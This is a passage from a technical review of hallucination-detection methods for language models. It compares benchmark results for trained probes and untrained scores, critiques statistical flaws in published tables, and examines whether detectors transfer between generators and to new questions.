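The activation group leads in five scenarios and the token-probability group in three, but the gap between first and second place is never more than 0.03. These are group averages, and scores vary widely within the activation group. Over all 17 datasets, SAPLMA and MIND both average about 0.75, while ICR Probe averages 0.59, lower than all ten untrained detectors. ICR Probe was trained on the same labels, so training on labels does not guarantee good performance.

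The best trained detector beats the best untrained one by 0.12 on tool calls and 0.09 on theorem problems. On school mathematics the two are practically tied, and on code, self-evaluation is slightly ahead. Choosing the best detector in each group after seeing the results inflates both groups' scores, probably more for the untrained group because it has ten candidates and the trained group has seven.

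For each generator, either SAPLMA or MIND has the highest overall average, 0.04 to 0.06 above the best untrained detector, but neither is consistently strong. On answers from retrieved documents, MIND has an AUC of 0.84 for Qwen3-14B but only 0.63 for Llama-3.2-3B.

The best untrained detector also changes with the generator. It is self-evaluation for both Qwen models, perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B and the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT for Llama-3.2-3B. BERTScore compares sentences by the similarity of their words' vector representations. As in Chauhan and colleagues' study, reliably choosing the best detector requires labeled answers.

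A partial test with Llama-3.3-70B covers seven datasets. A trained detector has the highest AUC on each, but the best one varies by dataset, and four different detectors rank first at least once. The margin over the best untrained detector ranges from 0.001 on MBPP, a code dataset, to 0.13 on SQuAD.

### Problems in the published tables

*OpenHalDet* chooses the direction of each score on the test set, so none of the AUCs in its main tables is below 0.50. An AUC of 0.40 therefore appears as 0.60. Someone using an untrained score would need labels to know that it should be reversed. Choosing the direction this way helps weak untrained scores most, since trained detectors learn a direction from the training answers.

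On small test sets, this rule can make a useless score look informative. The HumanEval AUCs for Llama-3.2-3B are multiples of 1/230, or halfway between two of them, which fits a test set with 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. A random score on such a set would get a reported AUC of about 0.59 on average, so self-evaluation's narrow lead on code is weak evidence that it works better there.

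The question-answering average for Qwen3-8B also includes a very small test. All 17 of the model's AUCs on HotpotQA are consistent with a test set that has only 64 pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer. Self-evaluation's AUC of 0.97 on this dataset counts as much towards the average as results from much larger datasets.

Some rows also don't contain what their names suggest. For Qwen3-8B, length-normalised entropy and perplexity have identical AUCs on 13 of 17 datasets. When the samples' token probabilities are missing, the code uses the main answer's instead, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. HaloScope's AUCs for the two smaller Llama models match on nine datasets. This is probably a copying error, since the models wrote different answers.

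Semantic entropy averages only 0.60 overall, but the implementation may be partly responsible. It weights the samples by the probability of the whole answer and doesn't adjust for length, whereas Farquhar and colleagues do. Suppose two long answers with different meanings have log-probabilities of −40 and −45. The first gets 99.3% of the weight, so the entropy is 0.04, whereas equal weights would give 0.69. This could explain why semantic entropy averages only 0.56 on school mathematics, where the generators write out their reasoning, while word overlap averages 0.74.

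The benchmark's efficiency measurements also show, unintentionally, how detectors perform when trained on few labels. They use up to 100 answers from each of four datasets, with at most 60 for training and 20 for testing. With Llama-3.2-3B, SAPLMA's average AUC is 0.58 and perplexity's is 0.77. With the full training sets, SAPLMA's is 0.72 and perplexity's is 0.67. The exact figures from the small sets are unreliable because there are so few test answers, but one would expect a neural network like SAPLMA to have a lower AUC when trained on too few labels.

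In the same measurements, perplexity and SAPLMA took about 5 seconds per 100 answers, while most methods that need repeated samples took more than 430, with nearly all of the extra time spent on sampling.

### Word overlap on small compressed models

Mittal and Mittal (November 2026) tested four untrained detectors on models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They ran Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 200 TriviaQA questions. Their simplest detector measures word overlap between the main answer and five sampled answers, using a score similar to ROUGE-L. They compared it with semantic entropy, the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT and a token-probability score.

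The table gives their AUCs with 95% intervals. The last column gives *OpenHalDet*'s results for the same Llama model, without the 4-bit compression, on 1,964 TriviaQA answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B, 12 correct answers | Qwen2.5-3B, 5 correct answers | Llama-3.2-3B, 1,964 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) | 0.825 (0.808–0.843) |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) | 0.845 (0.829–0.863) |
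| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) | 0.831 (0.813–0.849) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) | 0.791 |

On the compressed Llama model, word overlap scores 0.11 higher than SelfCheckGPT and 0.15 higher than semantic entropy. But there are only 12 correct answers for Llama and five for Qwen, so the intervals for all four detectors are 0.13 to 0.36 wide and overlap. In the larger test, SelfCheckGPT scores slightly higher than word overlap, although the two studies measure word overlap slightly differently.

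Mittal and Mittal emphasise that the ranking reverses between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But four detectors have only 24 possible orders, and four of those give a correlation at least this negative, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. On Qwen, the best and worst detectors are only 0.04 apart, far less than the width of any interval.

The labels may be part of the problem too. The compressed Llama model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and the Qwen model 2.5%, while Kossen and colleagues measured 26% for the older Llama-2-7B. Compression and model size could explain some of the gap, but the labels also rely on exact matches and word overlap with the reference, which can mark long correct answers as wrong. A detector based on word overlap could score better under these labels because it also favors short, uniform answers.

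The study found a clearer sign of bad labels on TruthfulQA, where all four detectors had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.59. The labelling method compared each answer's words with lists of correct and incorrect options and marked about 60% of answers as correct. Mittal and Mittal consider that share implausible for models of this size and attribute the low AUCs to the labels rather than the detectors.

However, better labels might not have helped much. On the uncompressed Llama model's TruthfulQA answers in *OpenHalDet*, which GPT-4o-mini labeled, semantic entropy reaches 0.54 and word overlap reaches 0.62, while SAPLMA and MIND both reach 0.75. *The Confidence Manifold* found a similar gap between semantic entropy and probes on this dataset. The audit includes no trained classifier, so it can't show this difference.

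Word overlap still looks like a useful baseline. Its average AUC across all the datasets and generators in *OpenHalDet* is 0.65, almost the same as both versions of SelfCheckGPT and above semantic entropy's 0.60. It beats SelfCheckGPT-NLI on theorem problems (0.67 against 0.53) and code (0.64 against 0.58), but does much worse on answers from retrieved documents (0.56 against 0.67). It doesn't need an NLI model, but it does need sampled answers. Mittal and Mittal say in one place that it requires no sampling, but their definition uses five samples.

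### Two versions of one benchmark

The first version of *HalluScan* reported an AUC of 0.88 for its best method, an NLI check against evidence. The May 2026 version reports an AUC of 0.584 for the same method. Its best method is self-evaluation, in which the generator rates its own answer, with an AUC of 0.688.

| Method | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| NLI check | 0.88 | 0.584 |
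| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.66 | 0.454 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.57 | 0.688 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.56 | 0.638 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.55 | 0.510 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.45 | 0.527 |

Almost everything about the test changed between the versions. The first had 24 questions, eight each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions), while the later one has 150. The generators shrank from 8 to 32 billion parameters to 1.5 to 3 billion, and the number of samples rose from two to five. The first version averaged AUCs over 12 combinations of generator and dataset, while the later one pools 600 answers into a single AUC. It isn't possible to tell how much each change contributed.

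The perfect scores in the first version need particular caution. Each combination had only eight answers, so if four were hallucinated, a random score would separate them perfectly from the other four once in 70 tries on average. The benchmark ran 72 such tests, so chance alone could produce a perfect score. Luck is unlikely to explain the NLI check's results, though, because it scored 1.00 on TruthfulQA for all four generators. According to its description, this method compares answers with evidence in the question's context, but TruthfulQA questions include no such evidence. If the benchmark used the reference answers instead, the detector had access to the correct answers.

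The later version's pooled AUC has a different weakness, because hallucination rates vary widely between datasets. About 93% of the TruthfulQA answers are hallucinated, but only five of the 200 ARC-Challenge answers are. A detector that flagged every TruthfulQA answer and no ARC-Challenge answers would have an AUC of about 0.95 on these two datasets, even though it did not distinguish between answers within either one. A detector that tended to give higher scores to ARC-Challenge answers could have an AUC below 0.50 even if it ranked answers well within each dataset.

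*HalluScan* reports that three of its six methods (semantic entropy, the judge and the check against retrieved evidence) ranked answers in the wrong direction on the small models, so it reversed their scores. It explains the semantic entropy result by suggesting that small models express correct answers in more varied ways than wrong ones.

The pooled results are weak evidence for such an inversion. Semantic entropy's AUC of 0.527 would have been 0.473 before the correction, and the judge's 0.510 would have been 0.490. With 600 answers, chance can move an AUC by about 0.05 in either direction, so both methods were probably close to uninformative. The check against retrieved evidence has an AUC of 0.454 after the correction, which implies 0.546 before it, so the correction made this method's pooled result worse.

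### What a shared benchmark controls

Belikova and Rykov (October 2026) describe a hallucination benchmark as a combination of choices: the answers and their origin, the unit that receives a label, the types of error, the labelling rule and the metric. A shared benchmark holds these choices constant for every detector, so different answers or labels can't explain why one detector scores higher than another. The ranking could still change under other choices.

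A benchmark can use mistakes that a model made in normal use, mistakes that researchers provoked, or mistakes that someone wrote into a correct text. A detector trained on edited texts may learn signs of the editing rather than of hallucination. In *OpenHalDet*, each generator writes its own answers, which avoids that problem. Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from supplied answers was no better than chance on answers the model had generated.

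A detector's score also depends on the type of error. A detector that checks answers against retrieved documents can do well at finding unsupported claims but miss errors in the documents themselves. Labels that only distinguish "correct" from "hallucinated" combine these types, so a detector could get a higher average by doing better on the more common one.

The unit of scoring can change how detectors rank, even on the same errors. Suppose an answer includes the wrong date "on 1 October 1998", and annotators mark all 17 characters. Detector A flags only "1998", and detector B flags "launched on 1 October 1998". Both flag the answer, so they tie when whole answers are scored. At the character level, B has an F1 of 0.79 and A has 0.38. A metric that gives credit only to predictions entirely inside the marked text would give A a 1 and B a 0.

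Belikova and Rykov proposed a metric of this last kind, called Span Coverage F1, and tested it on 154 answers that several people had annotated. They treated one person's marks as the prediction and combined the others' marks into a reference. The first reference included only characters that most of the others had marked, and the second included every character that any of them had marked. Switching to the second reference raised Span Coverage F1 from 0.41 to 0.75 but lowered F1 for exact matches from 0.29 to 0.07. A weakness of the new metric is that it gives a perfect score to a prediction of a single character inside each marked passage. The test involved no detectors, so it shows how much a score depends on the metric, but not how often published rankings would change.

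Researchers also have to convert each detector's output into the form a benchmark needs, and the conversion can affect the result. For a long answer, *OpenHalDet*'s NLI version of SelfCheckGPT uses the score of the most contradicted sentence, while the BERTScore version averages over all sentences. Their AUCs on theorem problems are 0.53 and 0.68, respectively. The two versions also compare sentences differently, so the conversion may explain only part of the gap.

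A detector's implementation can change its score even when the generator and questions are the same. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.884 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.791 in *OpenHalDet* and 0.691 in Mittal and Mittal's audit. Phillips and colleagues used ten samples, while the other two studies used five, and Mittal and Mittal also compressed the model. Semantic entropy beat a trained probe by 0.07 in Phillips and colleagues' test, but SAPLMA and MIND beat it by 0.04 and 0.07 in *OpenHalDet*.

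## Testing a trained detector on another model's answers

Developers replace their language models often, and a trained detector would be cheaper to use if it didn't need new labels each time. Researchers test this by training a detector on one generator's answers and running it on another's without further training. Detectors that read the generator's own activations usually drop to chance. Detectors that read only text, or the activations of one fixed second model, have performed almost as well on the new generator's answers in the tests so far.

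With several generators, the results form a grid in which each row is the generator whose answers trained the detector and each column is the generator whose answers tested it. The diagonal contains the ordinary results, where the two are the same. The fair comparison for any other cell is the diagonal value in its column, because some generators' errors are easier to detect than others'. Suppose a detector trained on model A's answers has an AUC of 0.70 on model B's answers. If a detector trained on B's answers gets 0.72 on them, transfer reduced the AUC only slightly, but if it gets 0.90, the reduction was large. An untrained score on B's answers is the other useful comparison, since it needs no labeled answers from any model.

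### Probes that drop to chance

A pilot experiment in *CHORD* produced such grids for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The researchers pooled up to 1,000 questions from each of seven datasets, which cover factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and tool calls. They trained the detectors on 20% of the pool and tested them on the rest. The three detectors were the SAPLMA and SEP probes and MM, which scores an answer by where its activations lie between the average activations for correct answers and those for hallucinated ones. All three had high AUCs on the diagonal and AUCs close to 0.5 everywhere else.

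The main test in the same study used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, training each detector on two families and testing it on the third. Four older trained detectors, including MM, SEP and SAPLMA, averaged between 0.498 and 0.518. Those three stayed between 0.48 and 0.54 in all 56 combinations of model and dataset, so none of them transferred successfully in any combination. The four detectors did better when the model stayed the same and only the dataset was new, averaging between 0.64 and 0.68.

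In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) found the same failure with a detector that uses far more of the activations. It records every layer's activations at every generated token and compresses them into a block of 12 × 32 × 128 numbers, whatever the model's depth or width. A small neural network then classifies the block. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with Qwen3-32B added to test a change of model size.

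The table compares the transferred detector with one trained on the target's own data and with mean token entropy, a score that requires no training. Each value is an AUC averaged over the generators and datasets in its row.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transferred | Trained on the target | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open, same generator | 0.837 | 0.868 | 0.802 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | School mathematics, same generator | 0.617 | 0.835 | 0.777 |
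| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | News summaries, same generator | 0.512 | 0.721 | 0.559 |
| News summaries | TriviaQA and NQ-Open, same generator | 0.537 | 0.872 | 0.814 |
| Two generators | Third generator, same dataset | 0.510 | 0.825 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, same dataset | 0.520 | 0.868 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B, same dataset | 0.517 | 0.839 | 0.787 |

The transferred detector beats mean token entropy only in the first row, where the generator stays the same and both datasets consist of short factual questions (NQ-Open comes from Natural Questions). Detectors don't transfer even between two Qwen3 models with the same tokenizer and design. The 0.510 for a new generator averages twelve combinations, so some could be well above 0.5 and others well below.

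The detector also keeps producing confident probabilities on a new generator's answers even though it ranks them at random, so its output doesn't reveal the failure. Its expected calibration error is 0.337, whereas a constant probability of 0.5 would have an error of zero because half the answers in these test sets are correct.

Retraining a detector for a new generator takes many labels. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, a detector retrained on about 3,800 labelled answers had an AUC of 0.815, below the 0.847 of mean token entropy. With about 9,500 labelled answers, the detector's AUC rose to 0.855. These labels cost little because they came from matching answers to reference strings, but a task without short reference answers would need people or a judge model to do the labelling.

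### Equal length, different coordinates

The vectors in the *CHORD* pilot had the same number of entries for all three models, so a probe trained on one model could run on the others without conversion. This only guarantees that the sum w · h can be computed. For the probe to work, each entry, such as the 100th, must also represent roughly the same thing in both models.

Nothing in training makes two separately trained models store the same information in the same activations. They start from different random weights, so each ends up with its own arrangement. If someone swapped two activations throughout a model, along with all the weights that read and write them, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a probe trained before the swap would read the wrong numbers.

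In a simple example, models A and B each have two activations. In A, the first averages 2 for hallucinated answers and 0 for correct ones, and the second carries no information about which answers are hallucinated. A probe trained on A learns the weights (1, 0). In B, the two activations are swapped, so the same probe uses only the uninformative one and has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe with weights (0, 1) would work as well on B as the original does on A.

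A result near chance is expected with thousands of activations, because two random directions in a space that large are almost at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between them is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If the noise is similar in all directions, a probe pointing in an unrelated direction picks up under 2% of the separation between correct and hallucinated answers.

Renumbering the activations wouldn't fully solve the problem. For each of 5,000 questions, *CHORD* found the ten nearest neighbours in each of two models' activations and measured how many the two sets had in common, which doesn't depend on how the activations are numbered. The overlap was 3% to 11%, well above the 0.2% expected by chance but still low. The models therefore differ in which questions have similar activations, as well as in where they store the information.

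### High transfer scores in FLaG

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) report a very different result in *FLaG*, with AUCs above 0.72 for every transfer between Llama and Qwen models. Their detector uses three activation vectors: the last token's, the average over the answer, and the difference between the answer's average and the question's. It also uses seven simpler numbers, including the answer's length and its average and lowest token log-probabilities. It assigns each answer partly to each of 64 groups, computes a separate linear score for each group and combines the scores.

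The seven simpler numbers have the same meaning for every model, so they could transfer, but they probably aren't enough to explain the result. Without the activations, the detector averaged only 0.66 over four datasets when trained and tested on the same Llama model. If the transfer grid used similar data, the activations must have helped, which is hard to reconcile with the failures of other probes. Llama-3-8B's activation vectors also have 4,096 numbers while Qwen2.5-7B's have 3,584, and the paper doesn't describe how a detector trained on one model's vectors can take the other's as input.

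Some of the pairs are a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them relatively little, so most activations keep their meaning. Transfer within such a pair is therefore a much easier test than transfer between separately trained models.

Detectors transferred from base to instruction-tuned models often scored above 0.80, while the best of Ye and colleagues' eight results for detectors trained and tested on the same instruction-tuned model is 0.795. One possible reason is that the detector's training data, taken from the base model, included the test questions. The two versions of a model often make the same mistakes, so a detector that had learned which questions the base model gets wrong would do well on the instruction-tuned version without recognising hallucinations. The paper doesn't state whether the questions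 in the transfer test were new to the detector. Until that is known, the 0.72 result is weak evidence that probes transfer between model families.

### Reading every generator's text with one model

Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid the problem of different coordinates by not using the generator's activations. They run the source passages, the question and the finished answer through a second model, the observer, which generates no text. They average the activations of one middle layer over the answer's tokens, reduce the result to 512 numbers and fit a logistic regression. The coordinates always match because the activations come from the same observer, whichever model wrote the answer. The method also works for commercial generators whose activations outsiders cannot see.

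The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of answers by six generators in which people marked every passage that the source text doesn't support. The training set had 15,090 answers and the test set had 2,700. The table gives the AUC for each generator with Qwen2.5-14B as the observer. The text classifier in the comparison is LettuceDetect, which was trained on the same collection and marks unsupported passages. The last column uses a weighted average of the two detectors' scores.

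| Generator | Share hallucinated | Text classifier | Observer probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |

The paper's range of 0.858 to 0.934 is for the combined detector, while the probe alone scores between 0.811 and 0.916. All six generators also appear in the training data, so the table shows that one probe can work on answers from many generators, but not that it works on answers from a new one.

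To test that, Rathmayr and colleagues retrained the probe with one generator left out at a time. All six generators answered the same prompts, so a probe trained without GPT-4's answers would still have seen five other answers to each of GPT-4's test prompts. In a stricter version, they also kept every test prompt out of the training set. Leaving out the generator then changed the AUC by −0.003 on average, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.013. They conclude that a new generator lowers the probe's AUC by at most about 0.02. This is the best-controlled evidence for transfer in these studies, although all six generators date from 2023 and the test covers only the probe, not the combined detector.

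Shared features of the text could still explain some of the success. Longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim, and length alone has an AUC of 0.664 on this test set. But when the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881. Training on labels also matters. When they instead asked each of four observer models whether the answer contained anything unsupported, the AUCs were between 0.42 and 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same models. They used a single untuned prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

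The task also suits an observer because RAGTruth supplies the source text, which the observer can compare with the answer without needing other facts. The fax clue has no source text, so the observer would need to have learned the answer or be able to recognise the kind of mistake that generators make. Lee and colleagues' failed transfer from supplied to generated answers suggests that a common observer doesn't guarantee success in that setting.

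A detector that ranks another model's answers well may still need a different threshold for them. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's F1 is 0.763 over all generators but about 0.40 for each of the two GPT models. Much of this drop comes from the base rate, which is about 10% for these two models and 34.9% in the full test set. Differences in base rate between generators also raise the probe's overall AUC, which is 0.894 on the pooled answers but averages 0.857 when calculated separately for each of the six generators.

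### Errors that another model inserted

Text classifiers don't need an observer because they take the same kind of input whichever model wrote the answer. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether these classifiers transfer, using peer reviews of machine learning papers. People wrote the reviews, and Qwen3-32B rewrote selected sentences to make false claims about the paper, such as a wrong number or a comparison that the paper doesn't contain. The researchers fine-tuned three Qwen models to detect the altered reviews and sentences. The largest reached an F1 of 0.90 for whole reviews and 0.91 for single sentences.

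Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B then inserted the errors in new test sets. The classifiers' F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the classifiers had not learned a writing style specific to Qwen3-32B.

This test is easier than most tests on a new generator. All three models followed the same instructions and the same list of 205 error types to edit single sentences in human-written reviews. A classifier could do well on all three by detecting signs of such an edit, such as a sentence that doesn't fit its neighbours. When a generator writes a whole answer itself, its mistakes depend on gaps in its knowledge, and two generators may differ much more in these gaps than in how they carry out an editing instruction.

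Lin and colleagues also tested the classifiers on errors that had not been deliberately inserted. Annotators found 20 false claims in 1,161 genuine reviews. The largest classifier, trained only on inserted errors, caught all 20 but had a false positive rate of 22.1%, which would mean roughly 250 false alarms if the rate applies to whole reviews. With so few errors, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 84% to 100%. The result suggests that training on inserted errors helps detect real ones, but human reviewers made these errors, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would detect a new language model's hallucinations.

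### Using relations between activations

An observer adds a second model to every check. The detector proposed in *CHORD* reads the generator's own activations and tries to find patterns in them that don't depend on the model. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the activations from several layers and several tokens of the answer, spreads each vector out to a common length by inserting zeros, and cuts it into blocks.
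2. It treats each block as a point in a graph. The link between two points records how far apart they are in layer, token and position within the vector, and how similar their contents are.
3. An attention network passes information along the links and reduces the graph to a single probability.
4. During training, it repeatedly sets one of the source models aside and favours updates that also improve the results on that model.

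The distance between two tokens' vectors can stay the same when a change of coordinates alters the individual activations. This happens, for example, if model B stores the same information as model A in a different order. A detector that looks for unusually large changes between neighbouring tokens could then work on either model.

The table gives AUCs averaged over all eight models, each tested with a detector trained only on other model families. InterrogateLLM, which reconstructs the question from the answer, has the highest average AUC of the untrained methods.

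| Detector | Four question sets | School mathematics | Code | Tool calls | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, MM, SEP or LapEigvals, whichever is best | 0.517 | 0.528 | 0.493 | 0.539 | 0.518 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.710 | 0.730 | 0.694 | 0.742 | 0.715 |
| *CHORD* without the attention network | 0.700 | 0.734 | 0.660 | 0.758 | 0.708 |
| *CHORD* without setting a model aside | 0.721 | 0.757 | 0.671 | 0.774 | 0.727 |
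| *CHORD*, complete | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.734 | 0.856 | 0.804 |

The complete detector has the highest AUC in all 56 combinations and beats InterrogateLLM's AUC by 0.089 on average. Most of that lead requires both parts of the method. Without the step that sets a model aside, the lead shrinks to about 0.01, and on code it disappears. The complete detector's gain is also smallest on code.

The reason for the gain is less clear than its size. In a simpler version without learned links, the researchers averaged the activations, using the distances as weights, and trained a classifier on the averages. Transfer AUC rose from about 0.5 with raw activations to between 0.69 and 0.73 with the best kind of relation. But an average of activations is still in the model's own coordinates, so the argument about distances doesn't explain why a classifier trained on these averages works on another model.

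Another possible explanation is that the source and target models answered questions from the same seven datasets. Averaging by distance raised the overlap between two models' nearest neighbours from 3–11% to 15–30%, so the same question became easier to recognise in both. A detector could then learn that certain kinds of question are hard and predict that a new model will fail on them too. The older probes had the same training questions but couldn't benefit in this way, because the same question gives them different inputs in each model.

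The study's other tests don't rule this out. When the model stayed the same and the dataset was left out of training, the detector had an AUC of 0.780, so it learns something that applies to new questions. But no test changed both the model and the dataset, and the researchers caution against treating their results as evidence for that case. A study could measure how much of the 0.804 depends on familiar questions by keeping all test prompts out of training, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, and then also testing on a new dataset.

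### What changes for untrained scores

An untrained score has no weights to transfer, so it can't fail the way a probe does, but it can still work well for one generator and poorly for another. The table shows AUCs from Dardini and Calegari for three generators on the same school mathematics problems. Like semantic entropy, EigenScore compares ten sampled answers, but it does so using their activations.

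| Untrained score | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.755 | 0.827 | 0.750 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.575 | 0.728 |
| P(True) | 0.685 | 0.844 | 0.575 |
| EigenScore | 0.714 | 0.535 | 0.597 |

P(True) is the best of the four for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Mistral's values are imprecise because it solved only about 7% of the problems and its balanced test set has around 120 answers. But such gaps between models also appear in larger tests. On TriviaQA, Ye and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 for perplexity with Llama-3-8B and 0.53 with Qwen2.5-7B.

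The test setup can affect AUC as much as the model generating the answers. In *CHORD*, semantic entropy's AUC on school mathematics stays between 0.70 and 0.74 for all eight models. For Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.73, compared with 0.58 in the table. Dardini and Calegari's models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which could contribute to the gap, as could differences in prompts, sampling or labels.

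Score-based classifiers fall between the two cases. They use the same kinds of scores for every generator, so they avoid the problem of arbitrary coordinates, but their learned weights and thresholds depend on how those scores behave, which may differ between generators. Chauhan and colleagues' results suggest that this could make transfer difficult, since token probabilities that work for GPT-4o are almost useless for Gemini-2.5-Pro on the same questions.

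*BEACON* (Bera, Nikhila and colleagues, 2026) describes its classifier as a cross-model method, but every answer in its experiments comes from Mistral-7B. The classifier uses gradient-boosted trees on 31 scores, which cover agreement between samples, token probabilities, and whether the answer changes when the generator reasons step by step or receives a reworded question. Its AUC is 0.812, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone.

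That comparison depends on how the researchers split the data. They pooled seven datasets and divided the answers at random, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. The share of hallucinated answers ranges from 27% on one dataset to 85% on another. Given the published dataset sizes and hallucination rates, a detector that used only the dataset each question came from would have an AUC of about 0.78. When the researchers trained and tested the classifier within each dataset separately, its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.75, always lower than the pooled result.

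The classifier may be able to identify the dataset from the scores, even though the researchers standardised every score within each dataset. Suppose many answers have an entropy of exactly 0. Standardising turns that 0 into −1 in a dataset with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, but into −1.5 in a dataset with an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A decision tree can easily separate these two values, so a step meant to make the datasets comparable can reveal which one an answer came from. The large gain over semantic entropy is therefore poor evidence that combining scores helps, and it is no evidence of how well the classifier would work on answers from other models.

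In the study, the averages of 7 of the 31 scores differ more than threefold between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of these scores need token probabilities. These differences affect untrained scores as much as trained classifiers, because both need a threshold to flag answers. If average token entropy is 0.1 for one generator and 0.3 for another, a threshold of 0.2 will pass most of the first generator's answers and flag most of the second's, even if both are equally accurate.

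Bera and colleagues leave the transfer test to future work. They propose standardising each score for every new generator, using 50 to 100 unlabelled answers, and expect this to recover most of the loss. Standardising would correct for differences in scale, but it could also remove real information. If the new generator's entropy is higher because it is wrong more often, standardising lowers its average entropy to the old generator's level. The classifier would then flag about the same share of answers as before and miss many of the additional errors.

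## What training teaches a detector that meets new questions

A trained detector can fail on new questions even when the generator stays the same. How much worse it performs depends on what it learned from its labels. It may have learned to recognise the generator's uncertainty, which exists on any subject, or only which kinds of training question the generator gets wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined this by training ten open-weight language models to predict their own accuracy. The predictions followed the models' accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on other subjects they mostly followed output consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one answer, whether right or wrong.

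### Separating accuracy from consistency

The study uses multiple-choice questions because the probabilities a model gives to the options determine both quantities exactly, without sampling. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. With M options and an entropy of H over them, output consistency is

1 − H / log M.

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option gets the 0.97, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

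The questions came from MMLU-Pro (exam questions on academic subjects), MedMCQA (medical exams) and generated arithmetic problems. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in all. The researchers kept whole categories out of training and used them for testing. The MMLU-Pro test, for example, used only computer science, history and philosophy. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a one-digit number, which is similar to the additions and larger multiplications in the training set.

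Each model read a question with its options and gave its confidence as a number between 0 and 1 before answering. Training adjusted small adapters inside the model and a linear probe on its last layer, so that this confidence came closer to the original model's accuracy. On the test categories, the trained confidence had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. When the untrained models stated their chance of being right in words, the correlation was 0.04.

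To find out which quantity the confidence followed, Yax and colleagues subtracted one correlation from another:

Δr = r(confidence, accuracy) − r(confidence, consistency).

A positive value means that confidence followed accuracy more closely.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average Δr |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | New categories of the same dataset | −0.12 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 |
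| Arithmetic | New category of the same dataset | +0.27 |
| Arithmetic | Both arithmetic versions | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 |

Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on the medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its predictions were much too high on questions where it firmly chose a wrong option. This is expected if the model could detect how firm its choice was but not whether that choice was right. If 80% of choices with a probability of 0.97 are right, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.78, even for the wrong ones.

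On arithmetic, the same model's correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Knowing that some categories are hard can't explain the 0.99, because all the test questions belong to one category. The adapters were trained on 108,000 problems, so they may have learned to do some of the arithmetic themselves, which would let them tell whether the original model's choice was right. The study doesn't test this explanation.

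The correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, accuracy tracking appeared later and only on the training questions, where it became almost perfect after several passes through the data. On the test categories, Δr stayed negative throughout. On arithmetic, Δr was negative only briefly and then rose on both training and test questions.

Yax and colleagues then compared each of the 38,581 test questions with the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the confidence was to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Much of this probably comes from the arithmetic questions. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence on arithmetic was only slightly more correlated with accuracy than with consistency (Δr of 0.02), and the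 correlation with distance fell to 0.07. The evidence that confidence tracks accuracy on unseen questions comes mainly from arithmetic.

Confidence followed consistency about as closely with the middle-layer probe as with the last-layer one, with a Δr of −0.13 on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. This ruled out a simpler explanation for the consistency result, that a probe on the last layer, which feeds directly into the answer probabilities, might just measure how concentrated they are.

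### What this means for other trained detectors

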